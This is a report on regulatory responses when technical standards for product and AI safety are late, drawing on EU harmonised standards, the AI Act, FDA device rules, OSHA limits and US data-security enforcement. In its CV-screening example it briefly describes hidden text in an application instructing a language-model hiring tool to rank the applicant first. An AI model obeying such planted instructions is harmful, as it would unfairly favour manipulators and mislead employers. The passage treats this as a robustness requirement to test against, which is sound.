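# What regulators do when technical standards for AI safety cannot be written in time

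## How safety law relies on technical standards, and what can stand in for them

Product safety law often states a goal and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards. A technical standard is a document that sets out how to build, test or manage something. Experts usually agree its text in a standards body's committees. Most standards bodies are private organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works worldwide, while the European Union (EU) relies on CEN, CENELEC and, for telecommunications, ETSI.

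Relying on technical standards spares legislatures from setting details such as the insulation of a cable, but it also ties the law to a timetable they don't control. If a law's duties start before the standards committees have finished, the authorities can write specifications themselves, issue interim guidance, enforce the broad duty as it stands, or postpone it. They have faced that choice with medical devices since the 1970s, later with cybersecurity, and now with artificial intelligence (AI).

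### The European model of 1985 and 2008

Until the mid-1980s the European Community, the EU's predecessor, tried to remove trade barriers by agreeing detailed technical rules product by product. In March 1985 Paul Channon, a British trade minister, told Parliament that this technical harmonisation had "proved disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985), and he backed a new plan from the European Commission, the Community's executive.

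Ministers of the member states approved the Council resolution *A new approach to technical harmonization and standards* (1985) on 7 May of that year. It rests on four principles. First, legislation contains only essential requirements, which are broad safety goals. Second, standards organisations write the technical specifications. Third, those specifications stay voluntary. Fourth, national authorities must presume that a product meets the essential requirements if its maker followed a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to give detail to a law. A producer may ignore the standard, but must then prove that the product complies.

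The Council thought the method would work only where legislators could separate essential requirements from manufacturing specifications. It made little sense if protecting the public meant putting a large number of specifications into the law. The Council expected it to suit safety rules better than health rules. National standards could fill gaps for a transitional period, once the Commission had consulted a committee of member states about them. The essential requirements had to be precise enough for certifiers to judge a product "straight away" when no standard existed.

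The European Parliament and Council recast the model in *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), a template for later product laws. It does not bind future legislators, though the two institutions called it a clear political commitment. The template keeps the condition that assessors must be able to judge a product without a standard. It also allows legislators to put technical detail into the law itself where health, safety or clarity require it. Legislators choose the checks for each type of product from a fixed list, ranging from the manufacturer's own assessment to inspection by a notified body, an organisation authorised to check products against EU law before sale. Notified bodies had performed unevenly, so the decision added compulsory criteria for them.

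### From request to listing

Regulation 1025/2012 currently governs how harmonised standards are made. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, describes it as the legal basis for using European standards, financing standardisation work, and rules on transparency and participation.

The European Commission first consults interested parties on a draft request for standards, which member states must then approve. Once a standards organisation accepts the request, a technical committee starts drafting. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes committees in which national delegations sit with representatives of small firms, consumers and social interests, and work by consensus. They seldom start from scratch, since many European standards began as international ones. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN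 and CENELEC, drafts the standards for the EU's AI Act. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, listing accuracy and robustness separately. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and advisers but do not write the text.

A finished standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. According to the Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), officials first check the text against the law, and they may refuse it or list it with restrictions. The presumption of conformity starts when the Commission publishes the standard's reference. A member state or the European Parliament can object before or after listing. The Commission then consults the member states and decides whether the standard keeps its legal effect.

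The process takes an average of 6.1 years from the drafting of the request to the listing, according to an official evaluation cited in *From delay to delivery* (2025), a position paper by Orgalim, the federation of European technology manufacturers. The committees' drafting of the standard takes about half of that time. The Commission's work on requests and listings takes the rest, so a late standard is not always the standards body's fault.

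Waiting for a listed standard lets a firm shift the burden of proof. If it follows the standard, it does not have to prove that its product complies, and an authority that doubts this must show that the product does not comply. This protection applies only to the requirements that the standard aims to cover, and the manufacturer must still identify the risks its product poses. *Presumption of conformity*, a note by KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standards, warns that even a listed standard may not cover every necessary aspect. Under the 1985 model, a member state can withdraw a dangerous product even if it has all the right certificates, and the Council foresaw that the standard itself might be at fault.

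Following a standard is formally voluntary, but in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, Gornet and Maxwell (2024) call it almost obligatory for firms that want to stay competitive, because every other way to show compliance takes more time and money. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

### What a firm faces without a standard

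Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the software must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and of robustness. Once this duty applies, it binds the company even if the Official Journal lists no standard for it.

The firm has to decide what accuracy means for a ranking of people. It could measure how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, or how well the candidates it favours later do in the job. These measures will give different results if the recruiters have poor judgement. The firm also has to set the minimum acceptable accuracy, and decide whether a good average excuses a high rate of wrongful rejections among, for example, older applicants. It faces similar choices about robustness. A change of font should not alter a candidate's rank, and a tool built on a language model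 should ignore hidden text in a CV that instructs it to put the applicant first.

The European Commission lets manufacturers choose how to prove compliance. They may use international standards, unlisted European standards or their own specifications, but they must then provide a fuller technical file explaining how the chosen method meets the essential requirement, for instance through a deeper risk assessment. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same test results without either having misread the Act. The Council wanted certifiers to manage without standards, but it is unlikely to have intended such disagreements.

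In many sectors the firm would also need a notified body. The 1985 resolution already provided for independent attestation where no standard existed, and Kommerskollegium reports that businesses in this position often face costly third-party assessments. Gornet and Maxwell explain that under the AI Act, the need for a notified body depends on how the system is used and whether the provider applied harmonised standards. Article 43 lets makers of hiring tools assess their own products even when no standard exists, whereas the maker of a remote biometric identification system would in that case have to go to a notified body. The CV-screening firm therefore avoids the fee and the wait, but it has no outside certificate to show if an authority later disagrees with its choices.

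### The four responses

The table compares a listed standard with the four responses available when there isn't one. Authorities can combine these responses, for example by publishing guidance while they draft a specification.

| Response | Who writes the text | Whether it binds | What a firm gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed harmonised standard (the normal case) | Committees of a standards body, at the Commission's request | No | Presumption of conformity |
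| Government-written specification | A public authority; in the EU, the Commission | Varies: compulsory in principle for medical devices, optional under some other laws | Presumption of conformity where the law grants it |
| Interim guidance | The regulator | No | No legal protection, but a strong argument before the same regulator |
| Principles-based duty, enforced as it stands | The legislature, in the original law | Yes | No detailed text to follow; the firm must persuade the regulator |
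| Postponement | The legislature, by amending the law | The duty does not bind until the new date | Freedom from the duty until then |

In the EU, government-written specifications are called common specifications. The Commission adopts them through an implementing act, a binding measure that normally follows a vote by a committee of member states. Kommerskollegium counted ten sectoral laws that provide for common specifications, and Article 41 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to adopt them for high-risk systems. For the CV-screening firm, a common specification might name the accuracy measure, the kind of test data and a minimum score. Authorities would then have to presume that a tool meeting the specification complied with the requirements it covered, as they would under a listed standard.

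The usual argument for this course is speed, but Orgalim replies that drafting a common specification is not necessarily faster and uses up experts who are already scarce. The federation also warns that some parties might stall a standard if they expected a better deal from the Commission. Orgalim represents companies with a stake in the existing system, so it is not disinterested. But its point about experts is hard to dismiss, because the Commission would need people who know how to test a ranking system, and many of them already sit on the committees or work for the firms.

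A regulator can issue interim guidance without a committee vote. It might, for example, advise makers of hiring tools to report error rates separately for men and women, and to test the tool with reworded applications. The Commission's Blue Guide, a general handbook on product rules, is an existing example of guidance. Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide*, a law firm's commentary, stresses that the handbook is not binding, but another firm's commentary, White & Case's *Revised EU "Blue Guide" on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*, observes that national authorities use and cite it extensively. A company that follows guidance can therefore expect the authority to be sympathetic, though a court may read the Act differently.

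A code of practice is similar to guidance. Companies and other parties help draft it, and a firm may follow it to show compliance with a legal duty. The European Commission says that codes, unlike harmonised standards, carry no presumption of conformity.

A regulator can enforce the existing duty without any new text. A principles-based duty states an outcome or a level of care, and the regulator judges each case. With a hiring tool, a rejected applicant might complain, and an authority would then demand the technical file. The firm would have to justify its measure and threshold by comparison with what competent developers were doing when it sold the tool. It would learn whether it had complied only when the authority reached a decision. Other makers of hiring tools would also learn from the case if the authority published its reasoning.

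There may be no good alternative for part of the problem. Gornet and Maxwell argue that violations of fundamental rights depend too much on context for a technical standard to certify that there are none, and that a judge has to decide. In their view, the CV-screening firm could use a standard to measure error rates, but not to settle whether its ranking unlawfully discriminates. They still want standards to be used to spread good practice.

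Postponement delays a requirement without changing it. The CV-screening firm could sell its tool without proving accuracy under the AI Act, though data-protection and anti-discrimination law would still apply. Job applicants would go without the Act's protection in the meantime. A rival that had paid for testing early would gain little from it. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules in 2026.

### Legitimacy, technical quality and obsolescence risk

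Three tests serve to compare these responses with one another and with the standards they replace.

Legitimacy depends on who decided, by what procedure and under what review. Harmonised standards are not automatically legitimate. Anyone can apply to join a national standards body, but Gornet and Maxwell note that members pay fees and that industry is the largest group of stakeholders in ISO. Private organisations write the standards, and mainly private ones check products against them, while public institutions only approve and supervise. By contrast, a public authority decides on common specifications, but Kommerskollegium finds it unclear who will take part in the drafting and whether anyone must be consulted beforehand.

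Legislators can provide for some review of common specifications, which a European Parliament summary of rules on electrical and electronic equipment describes as a last resort. If Parliament thinks a specification does not fully meet the law's requirements, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission must assess the explanation but may leave the specification unchanged. Guidance usually has weaker safeguards. Noerr complains that the Commission has stretched legal definitions beyond their wording and presented this as interpretation.

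Technical quality concerns whether following the text makes the product safer, which a high rate of compliance cannot establish. If a standard required the CV-screening firm to record its accuracy but set no minimum, the firm could comply fully and still wrongly reject just as many applicants. A sound text can also serve a different purpose from the law's. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, has goals and definitions that do not match the quality-management duty in the AI Act, so the European Commission requested a new standard. The most direct evidence of quality would compare errors or injuries with and without the text. Where nobody has collected such evidence, regulators must rely on expert review and records of failures.

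Obsolescence risk depends on how soon a text stops fitting the technology and how easily it can be changed. Broad requirements go out of date more slowly than detailed ones. The European Commission holds that broad requirements need no regular updating, because assessors apply them using the technical knowledge available at the time of sale. But a robustness test designed for keyword-matching software would miss the hidden instruction that fools a language model. The European standards organisations review each standard at least every five years, but a review only starts the revision process, and Orgalim mentions anecdotal cases in which updating a harmonised standard to the latest ISO version took up to ten years. A regulator can withdraw guidance on its own authority, whereas the Commission has to adopt another implementing act to change a common specification.

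The Commission wants standards to be finished sooner. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a joint review of the standardisation regulation, the 2008 framework and the rules on market surveillance, under the name "European product act". In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines, define common specifications as a targeted fallback and let firms rely on interim documents while the committees finish the standards. The Commission estimates that the proposal would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council have not yet adopted it. Adach lists poor adaptation to software among the present system's faults, and even in four years the maker of a CV-screening tool could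 replace its language model several times.

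## 1976–2009: Government-written specifications for medical devices

In 1976, nearly a decade before the European Community left technical detail to standards bodies, the US Congress called on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, to write specifications for medium-risk devices. By 1990 the FDA had not issued any. The European Commission later wrote specifications on a much smaller scale, for tests that screen blood for HIV and hepatitis, and maintained them for two decades.

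### The American plan

Before 1976 the FDA could usually act against a dangerous device only after it had gone on sale. By 1975, reports of harm from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, included at least 16 deaths, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). In 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which divided devices into three classes.

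Class I covers simple products such as bandages and tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registration, truthful labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class III covers the most critical products, such as heart valves, and makers normally have to prove that a device is safe and effective before the FDA approves it for sale. Class II is between the two and included hearing aids, catheters and blood pumps. Congress considered general controls insufficient for these devices but thought experts knew enough to write a performance standard for each type. These standards were compulsory, government-written specifications that could cover a device's construction, materials, testing and labelling.

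To issue a single performance standard, the FDA had to publish five notices:

1. It announced the start of the proceeding, and manufacturers could ask it to move the device to another class instead.
2. It invited people to submit an existing standard or offer to develop one.
3. It accepted or rejected the offers and announced its decision to proceed.
4. It published a proposed standard for comment.
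5. It issued the final standard.

An advisory committee also had to review the proposal if a manufacturer asked. These steps went well beyond the ordinary procedure for federal rules. In 1981 President Reagan also ordered agencies to show that a rule's benefits outweighed its costs, and the White House budget office began to review major rules before publication.

### Why the FDA issued no standards

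The FDA classified devices with help from panels of outside experts, and far more types ended up in Class II than Congress had foreseen. Congress's audit office counted 1,093 types that the FDA had placed or proposed to place there, or 63% of all those classified (GAO, 1983). Several of the 68 device experts the auditors interviewed blamed the panels, saying that some members had picked the middle class out of habit and some had asked whether a device could possibly injure a patient instead of whether it probably would.

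The FDA had far too few staff to write and enforce the standards. One of its bureaus, which already wrote standards for radiation-emitting products, needed more than three years and about 40 staff-years to draft each one, and another 24 staff-years annually to enforce it. At that rate, drafting 1,093 standards would have required nearly 44,000 staff-years. The FDA's combined device and radiation staff amounted to 779 staff-years in 1983, so drafting would have occupied all of them for 56 years. A bone plate is probably easier to specify than an X-ray machine, but even if each standard had taken a tenth as much work, enforcement alone would have required more than three times that staff. The FDA itself estimated that the whole task would take 120 years.

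The standard for cardiac defibrillators, which restart the heart with an electric shock, shows what took so long. The FDA started work on it in 1973, before the law passed, and hired a laboratory in Utah, which produced a first draft that December. Four more drafts followed as manufacturers, doctors, nurses and hospital engineers commented. In 1978 the FDA passed the text to a private association for medical instrumentation, which spent more than three years reviewing and revising it. In April 1982, nine years after the work began, the American National Standards Institute, a private body, adopted the text as a voluntary standard that nobody was legally required to follow.

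In February 1980, the FDA also proposed endorsing private, voluntary standards, and it listed 97 devices as its highest priorities. Opponents objected that Congress had given the agency no such power, that the public would have no chance to comment, and that firms would treat an endorsed standard as compulsory. The FDA's lawyers agreed that the plan bypassed the law on rulemaking, and the agency dropped it in 1981.

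The law did not make clear whether the FDA had to issue a standard for every Class II device. It defined these devices as those that needed a performance standard, but also said that the FDA "may" issue one. At a hearing in 1984, the FDA's chief counsel said that the agency had a duty to issue the standards, and that it could start with the most urgent devices but had to keep working down the list. A manufacturers' association replied that the law was ambiguous. The FDA asked Congress for discretion to choose which devices would get standards, but did not receive it until 1990.

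Many of the experts thought that the missing standards had done little harm. Of the 34 who gave an opinion, 30 wanted to change the legal requirement, and several pointed out that nobody was complaining about Class II devices. Some warned that a standard might be obsolete on publication or might discourage new designs. The experts had only weak evidence that the devices were safe, because the FDA had no reliable way of learning about injuries. Charles Bowsher, the head of the audit office, told Congress in *Medical Devices* (Bowsher, 1989) that auditors had later studied device problems in hospitals and found that fewer than 1% had come to the FDA's attention. He also confirmed that none of the 854 medium-risk device types he counted at the time had a performance standard yet.

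### Clearance by comparison

To clear new devices for sale, the FDA came to rely on section 510(k) of the act, which Congress had intended for a lesser role. It required a manufacturer to notify the agency 90 days before selling a new device. If the FDA found the device "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the 1976 law, the manufacturer could usually sell it without full approval. Class II devices were also supposed to meet performance standards, but none existed.

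The FDA told Congress in 1987 that it spent about 20 hours comparing a new device with an older one, against 1,200 hours on a full approval. It interpreted equivalence generously, and by the end of 1982 it had accepted about 98% of the 17,209 notifications it had reviewed. Even in Class III, the Institute of Medicine reports, 1,007 products entered the market by comparison between 1977 and 1982, and only 128 through full approval. Manufacturers could also compare a new device with one from the year before, which the FDA had cleared by comparison with an even older one.

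The comparison did not establish that a device was safe. The FDA had never tested most of the pre-1976 devices at the start of these chains, and its lawyers did not regard a clearance as a finding of safety or effectiveness. The GAO auditors describe a company that wanted to copy a competitor's cassette for an infusion pump, a machine that feeds fluid into a patient at a controlled rate. It had not yet made its own, so it sent the FDA a photograph of the competitor's cassette and specifications based on it. The FDA cleared the company's cassette. After it went on sale, FDA tests found a design fault that endangered patients.

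The FDA had avoided writing specifications that might go out of date, but the old products it used as a benchmark could also become outdated. In 1987 the chairman of a House subcommittee observed that a device launched fifty years after the law would have to be only as safe as one from before 1976.

Some of the experts nevertheless defended the procedure. One had worked on an application for a new kind of diagnostic test based on monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target. He thought the test was a real breakthrough and that patients would still have been waiting for it if the FDA had demanded full approval. His example is a fair argument for speed, but it does not justify the procedure in the case of the pump cassette, where a simple bench test before sale might have revealed the fault.

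### Special controls and recognised private standards

Congress gave up the original plan in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990. It redefined Class II around "special controls", which included performance standards, guidelines, patient registries and monitoring after sale. The FDA had to impose only those it judged necessary. Congress also reduced the procedure for performance standards to an ordinary proposal, comment period and final rule. Finally, it wrote the FDA's broad reading of equivalence into law, so a maker could compare its product with any device lawfully on the market, not only with one from before 1976.

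The change gave guidance a formal place in the system. A guideline could set out the tests a manufacturer should run and the data it should submit, and the FDA could revise it without writing a new regulation. But the Institute of Medicine points out that the FDA issued few special controls, so many Class II devices continued to face only general controls and a comparison with an earlier device, even though Class II was meant for devices for which general controls were not enough.

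The FDA issued its first compulsory performance standard for a medical device in May 1997, 21 years after Congress had asked for such standards. *Medical Devices; Establishment of a Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires* (1997) covers the wires that connect patients to machines such as heart monitors. Someone could plug an unprotected connector into a power source and electrocute the patient. The FDA adopted an existing technical solution. Its *Performance Standard for Electrode Lead Wires and Patient Cables* requires manufacturers to build connectors according to one subclause of a 1988 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a private standards body. The FDA later used the rule as one of two special controls for certain electrode cables.

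Later in 1997 Congress gave the FDA a power it had lacked in 1980, to recognise all or part of a private standard by publishing a notice, without a long rulemaking. A manufacturer that follows a recognised standard can declare this in its application instead of proving the same point by other means. This resembles the European listing of harmonised standards but gives firms less protection. The FDA warns that conformity may not always be a sufficient basis for its decision.

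Recognition was much easier to keep current than performance standards. The FDA published its 65th list of changes in February 2026, in *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026), an average of more than two lists a year since 1997. In Compliance's *FDA Updates Recognized Standards List* (2026) reports that this update added 31 standards, including some on the cybersecurity of health software, and modified more than 75 entries. But private committees still decide which subjects get a standard, and a law firm's analysis, Epstein Becker Green's *Unpacking Averages CDRH Recognition of Consensus Standards Appears to Overlook Software*, argues that software has had too little attention. Congress removed the legal obstacle but did not address the old complaint that the public had no say, and the FDA can recognise a standard without asking for comments first.

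### European specifications for blood tests

In October 1998 the European Parliament and the Council adopted a directive on in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples such as blood. Most of these devices came under the 1985 model of essential requirements and harmonised standards. The legislators made an exception for the riskiest tests, especially those that protect the blood supply, because a missed infection in a donor can pass to a patient. Public authorities in some member states already set specifications for these tests, and the legislators wanted common European specifications to replace them.

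While the law was still a draft, the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet reported in *European IVD Directive draft includes "common technical specifications" for highest-risk tests* that a good quality-management system would no longer be enough for manufacturers of these tests. They would also have to send a design dossier to a notified body and show that the test met the common technical specifications, an early form of what EU law now calls common specifications.

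The specifications were late too. A year before the directive took effect, according to Clinica's *Industry still waiting for details of common technical specifications*, manufacturers still did not know exactly which products they would cover. The Commission adopted them in May 2002, three and a half years after the directive itself. The delay mattered less because manufacturers could keep using the old national rules until December 2003.

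The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 May 2002 on common technical specifications* (2002/364/EC) covers tests for the main blood groups and for five viruses: HIV, HTLV (which can cause leukaemia) and hepatitis B, C and D. Much of it concerns two kinds of error, measured by sensitivity (the probability of a positive result when the infection marker is present) and specificity (the probability of a negative result when it is absent).

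The annex sets how many samples manufacturers must use and what results they must reach. The consolidated text published as the European Commission's *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices* (2012) contains the version from November 2009. The maker of an HIV test for screening blood donations must try it on at least 400 samples positive for HIV-1, the most widespread type of the virus, and 100 positive for HIV-2, and the test must detect every one. The test must also reach a specificity of at least 99.5% on 5,000 donations from unselected donors, which allows at most 25 false positives if all the donors are uninfected. The maker must also test 200 samples from hospital patients and 100 from people whose blood is likely to interfere with the test, such as pregnant women.

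If a test misses none of 500 infected samples, and those samples are typical of the ones it will be used on, one can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 0.6%. (The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of samples.) Typical samples are hard to assemble because HIV has many subtypes and an infection is hardest to detect in its first weeks, so the Commission also requires a range of subtypes and series of samples taken from newly infected people. For early infection, a test has to match the state of the art rather than reach a fixed score, so the requirement tightens as competing products improve.

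A test that met the specifications gained the presumption of conformity. Manufacturers generally had to follow the specifications. To depart from them, a manufacturer needed a good reason and a solution at least as safe.

The Commission adopted the text through a committee of member states, and the directive provided for scientific experts from interested parties to help draft it. The Commission did not publish a list of drafters, but some public laboratories had the right experience. One was the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, Germany's federal agency for vaccines and biomedicines. As the institute explains in *EU Reference Laboratory IVD*, its laboratory had evaluated diagnostic tests and checked production batches under German medicines law before the European directive existed. *PEI IVD Testing Laboratory* records that the laboratory continued to check batches of HIV, HTLV and hepatitis tests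 under the directive. Laboratories like this could tell drafters which scores the available tests achieved and later check whether products still reached them.

The Commission left its specifications unchanged for almost seven years, then revised them twice in 2009. The European Commission (2009) first refined the definition of a rapid test, updated scientific references and revised the requirements for HIV screening. In November it replaced the whole annex through its *Commission Decision of 27 November 2009 amending Decision 2002/364/EC* (2009), citing technical progress and the improved sensitivity of devices. It updated the specifications again in 2019, also citing changes in the intended use of certain tests, and in 2020. In 2022 it adopted successor specifications under the 2017 device laws.

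Adding a new disease was slower than updating the numbers for an old one. In 2007 Britain asked the Commission to put tests for variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease linked to infected beef, on the list of highest-risk products. The decision came in 2011, and *Companion Diagnostics for Targeted Cancer Drugs* cites the delay as evidence that the list was cumbersome to change.

### Why the European attempt went better

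The Commission wrote specifications for two families of blood tests, whereas the FDA faced more than a thousand types of device with little in common. Work on HIV tests also carried over to hepatitis tests, since evaluating either required infected samples, uninfected donors and a count of errors. A standard for hearing aids would have given the FDA little help in writing one for catheters.

But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because the FDA also failed when it attempted fewer standards. By early 1983 it had chosen 11 devices for compulsory standards, and in June it opened proceedings for ventilators, which help patients breathe. Seven years later it had not completed any of the standards.

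Blood tests were also easier to specify. An infected sample stays infected whoever runs the test, so two laboratories can check a manufacturer's figures and expect similar results. The safety of a ventilator depends heavily on its settings, its maintenance and the nurse who watches it. Most of the experts the GAO interviewed blamed improper use and poor maintenance for the majority of device failures, and a specification for the machine can do little to prevent either. The FDA's lead-wire rule supports this explanation, because it addressed one physical hazard that an inspector could check by looking at a connector, and a technical solution already existed.

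Existing expertise also mattered. The FDA had to pay an outside laboratory to develop its defibrillator standard, and some of the experts doubted that the agency had enough trained staff to write standards. In Europe, public laboratories had tested blood products for years, and the Commission could build on specifications that national authorities already used.

The burdensome procedure partly explains why the FDA adopted so few performance standards, and it is the explanation most favorable to the agency. The procedure required five notices and a cost-benefit review, which is more work than a vote in a committee of member states. But the FDA still adopted very few standards after Congress simplified the procedure in 1990. By then it had an alternative that took far less work, the 20-hour comparison, so it had little reason to put 40 staff-years into a standard.

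The European Commission produced a usable text and kept it reasonably current, but that does not prove that fewer patients caught HIV or hepatitis from transfusions as a result. Manufacturers might have improved their tests anyway to win contracts from blood banks. The FDA licensed blood-screening tests individually as biological products, outside the Class II system, so the two governments were attempting different tasks. The European case supports government-written specifications for a few similar products whose errors a laboratory can count, but gives much less support to using them across a whole industry.

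### Workplace limits that stayed in 1971

Another American regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), issued its first specifications quickly but could not update them. The 1970 law that created OSHA briefly allowed it to adopt existing standards without a hearing or public comment. In 1971 OSHA used this power to set legal limits for about 400 substances in workplace air. It took most of the limits from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association of workplace health specialists.

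The association kept revising its list, and by 1987 the list included 168 substances that OSHA did not regulate. OSHA could no longer copy the changes because the shortcut had expired, so it had to go through a full rulemaking. Before 1989 it had issued only 24 substance-specific standards that way, according to the summary in ELR's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992).

In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by setting limits for 428 substances in a single rule. It grouped the substances by their effects on health, such as irritation or cancer, instead of estimating the risk from each one. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, both challenged the rule. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 1992 because OSHA had not supported its limits with substantial evidence. OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993 and revoked them in June, restoring those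 in force before 1989 (OSHA, 1993).

The court's concern was reasonable, because a limit that is too strict can impose large costs for no benefit. But OSHA did not have to meet that test for the limits it copied in 1971, and the ruling left those older, less carefully examined figures in place. Copying a private standard can fill a gap quickly, but if Congress allows a regulator to do so only once, the law keeps the old edition while the private body revises its standard. In 2014, 43 years after adopting its exposure limits, OSHA was still reconsidering how to revise them (OSHA 2014).

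## 2003–2018: Cybersecurity rules that required reasonable protection

American regulators of data security mostly chose to set broad duties and let each firm work out the details, instead of writing specifications. From 2003 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required hospitals and insurers to protect electronic patient records by "reasonable and appropriate" means. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had no data-security rule for most companies, so it brought cases under a general ban on unfair business practices that dates from 1938.

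### The health-data Security Rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) required HHS to adopt security standards for health records. HHS normally had to take them from a body accredited by the American National Standards Institute and could write its own only if no suitable standard existed. It looked for a standard that covered every aspect of security, suited both large hospitals and small practices, and did not depend on a particular technology, but found none in 1998 or in 2003.

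HHS therefore drafted the rule itself. Its 1998 proposal contained 69 detailed measures and drew about 2,350 comments. Many commenters called the list too burdensome, and many warned that technology was changing so fast that specific requirements could become obsolete or even hold back progress. HHS's final rule, *Health Insurance Reform* (2003), describes the duties in terms "as generic as possible".

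HHS kept 13 compulsory measures, including a risk analysis, because it thought nobody could protect records without them. It made others, such as encryption, "addressable", which means an organisation must adopt them if they are reasonable in its circumstances. If a measure isn't reasonable, the organisation must record why, and then either use an alternative or explain how it meets the broader requirement without one. For example, a small practice might keep paper copies of its records instead of buying software that detects tampering. Most organisations had until April 2005 to comply, almost nine years after Congress passed the law.

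In 2016 and 2017 HHS audited 166 health-care organisations and 41 of their contractors. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) reports that only 14% of the organisations had substantially met their duty to analyse risks, and that 94% had failed to reduce those risks to a reasonable level. The contractors did little better, at 17% and 88%.

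Weak enforcement explains poor compliance with the Security Rule at least as well as the rule's generic wording does. The rule covers most of the American health-care system, but in 2023 HHS reached only seven settlements over possible violations. Despite the generic wording, risk analysis was one of the 13 compulsory measures, and HHS had published a great deal of guidance on it. HHS believes that many of the breaches it investigated would have been smaller, or would not have happened, if the organisations had followed the existing rule.

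In 2021, a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million fine that HHS had imposed on the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center for losing patient data on an unencrypted laptop and two USB drives. The rule required "a mechanism" to encrypt data, but the court noted that it set no standard for how well the mechanism had to work. In the court's view, even having employees sign an agreement to encrypt their devices could count as a mechanism. HHS disagrees with this interpretation, which the rule's generic wording made possible.

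In January 2025 HHS proposed a more specific rule. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*, it would require encryption, annual simulated attacks and multifactor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password. Organisations would also have to divide their networks into segments, which makes it harder for an intruder to move between systems. The National Law Review reports that HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9.3 billion. HHS (2025) recorded 4,747 comments, and in December 2025 more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked it to withdraw the proposal.

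HHS has not adopted its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule. The department first planned to finish the new rule in May 2026, then moved it to its list of long-term actions with a target of July 2027. That date is a nonbinding estimate, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). The 2003 rule, which HHS last revised in 2013, still applies.

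HHS also considered adopting private standards instead, but again found no accredited standard that covered the whole subject. It could have adopted narrower ones, such as those for sending medical images securely. But the law lets HHS change each of its own standards only once every 12 months, while private bodies revise theirs at irregular intervals. HHS would have had to amend its rule constantly or leave old editions in force, as OSHA did with its workplace exposure limits.

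### Wyndham and fair notice

The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that harm. The law does not mention computers, but by August 2015 the FTC had brought more than 50 data-security cases, according to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Most companies settled, so courts had few chances to decide whether the FTC could use its general power for data security.

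Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and caused $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC’s Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC sued in 2012, accusing Wyndham of failing to use encryption, firewalls and hard-to-guess passwords. Wyndham contested the suit, arguing that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity and had never told companies what security it expected.

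The Third Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. It explained that a company can demand a precise statement of an agency's interpretation if the agency asks the court to defer to that interpretation, but here the FTC was asking the court to apply the law itself. Wyndham was therefore "not entitled to know with ascertainable certainty" what the FTC expected, according to the ruling as quoted in Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015). It was enough that the company could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair.

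The court thought a company could work this out by comparing the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security. It admitted that some cases would be borderline, but did not think Wyndham's was one of them, because the FTC had accused the company of having no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one. The court thought that, at least after the second break-in, Wyndham should have realised that its security could fail this test. The FTC had also published a guidebook for businesses in 2007 that warned against many of the same practices. The guidebook was not binding, but it made it harder for Wyndham to say that it had no warning.

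The ruling let the FTC's lawsuit, the best-known case about reasonable security, continue but did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law. The parties settled in December 2015, before a judge had said what reasonable security was. Wyndham agreed to annual audits based on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a private standard that the card companies maintain.

### LabMD and the vague order

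A file with personal information on about 9,300 people leaked from LabMD, a company that tested patients' samples for cancer, through a file-sharing program on a company computer. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security programme. According to Ifrah Law, the company had to put an employee in charge, adopt reasonable safeguards against the risks it identified, supervise its suppliers and pay for an independent assessment every two years. The FTC did not specify any particular safeguard.

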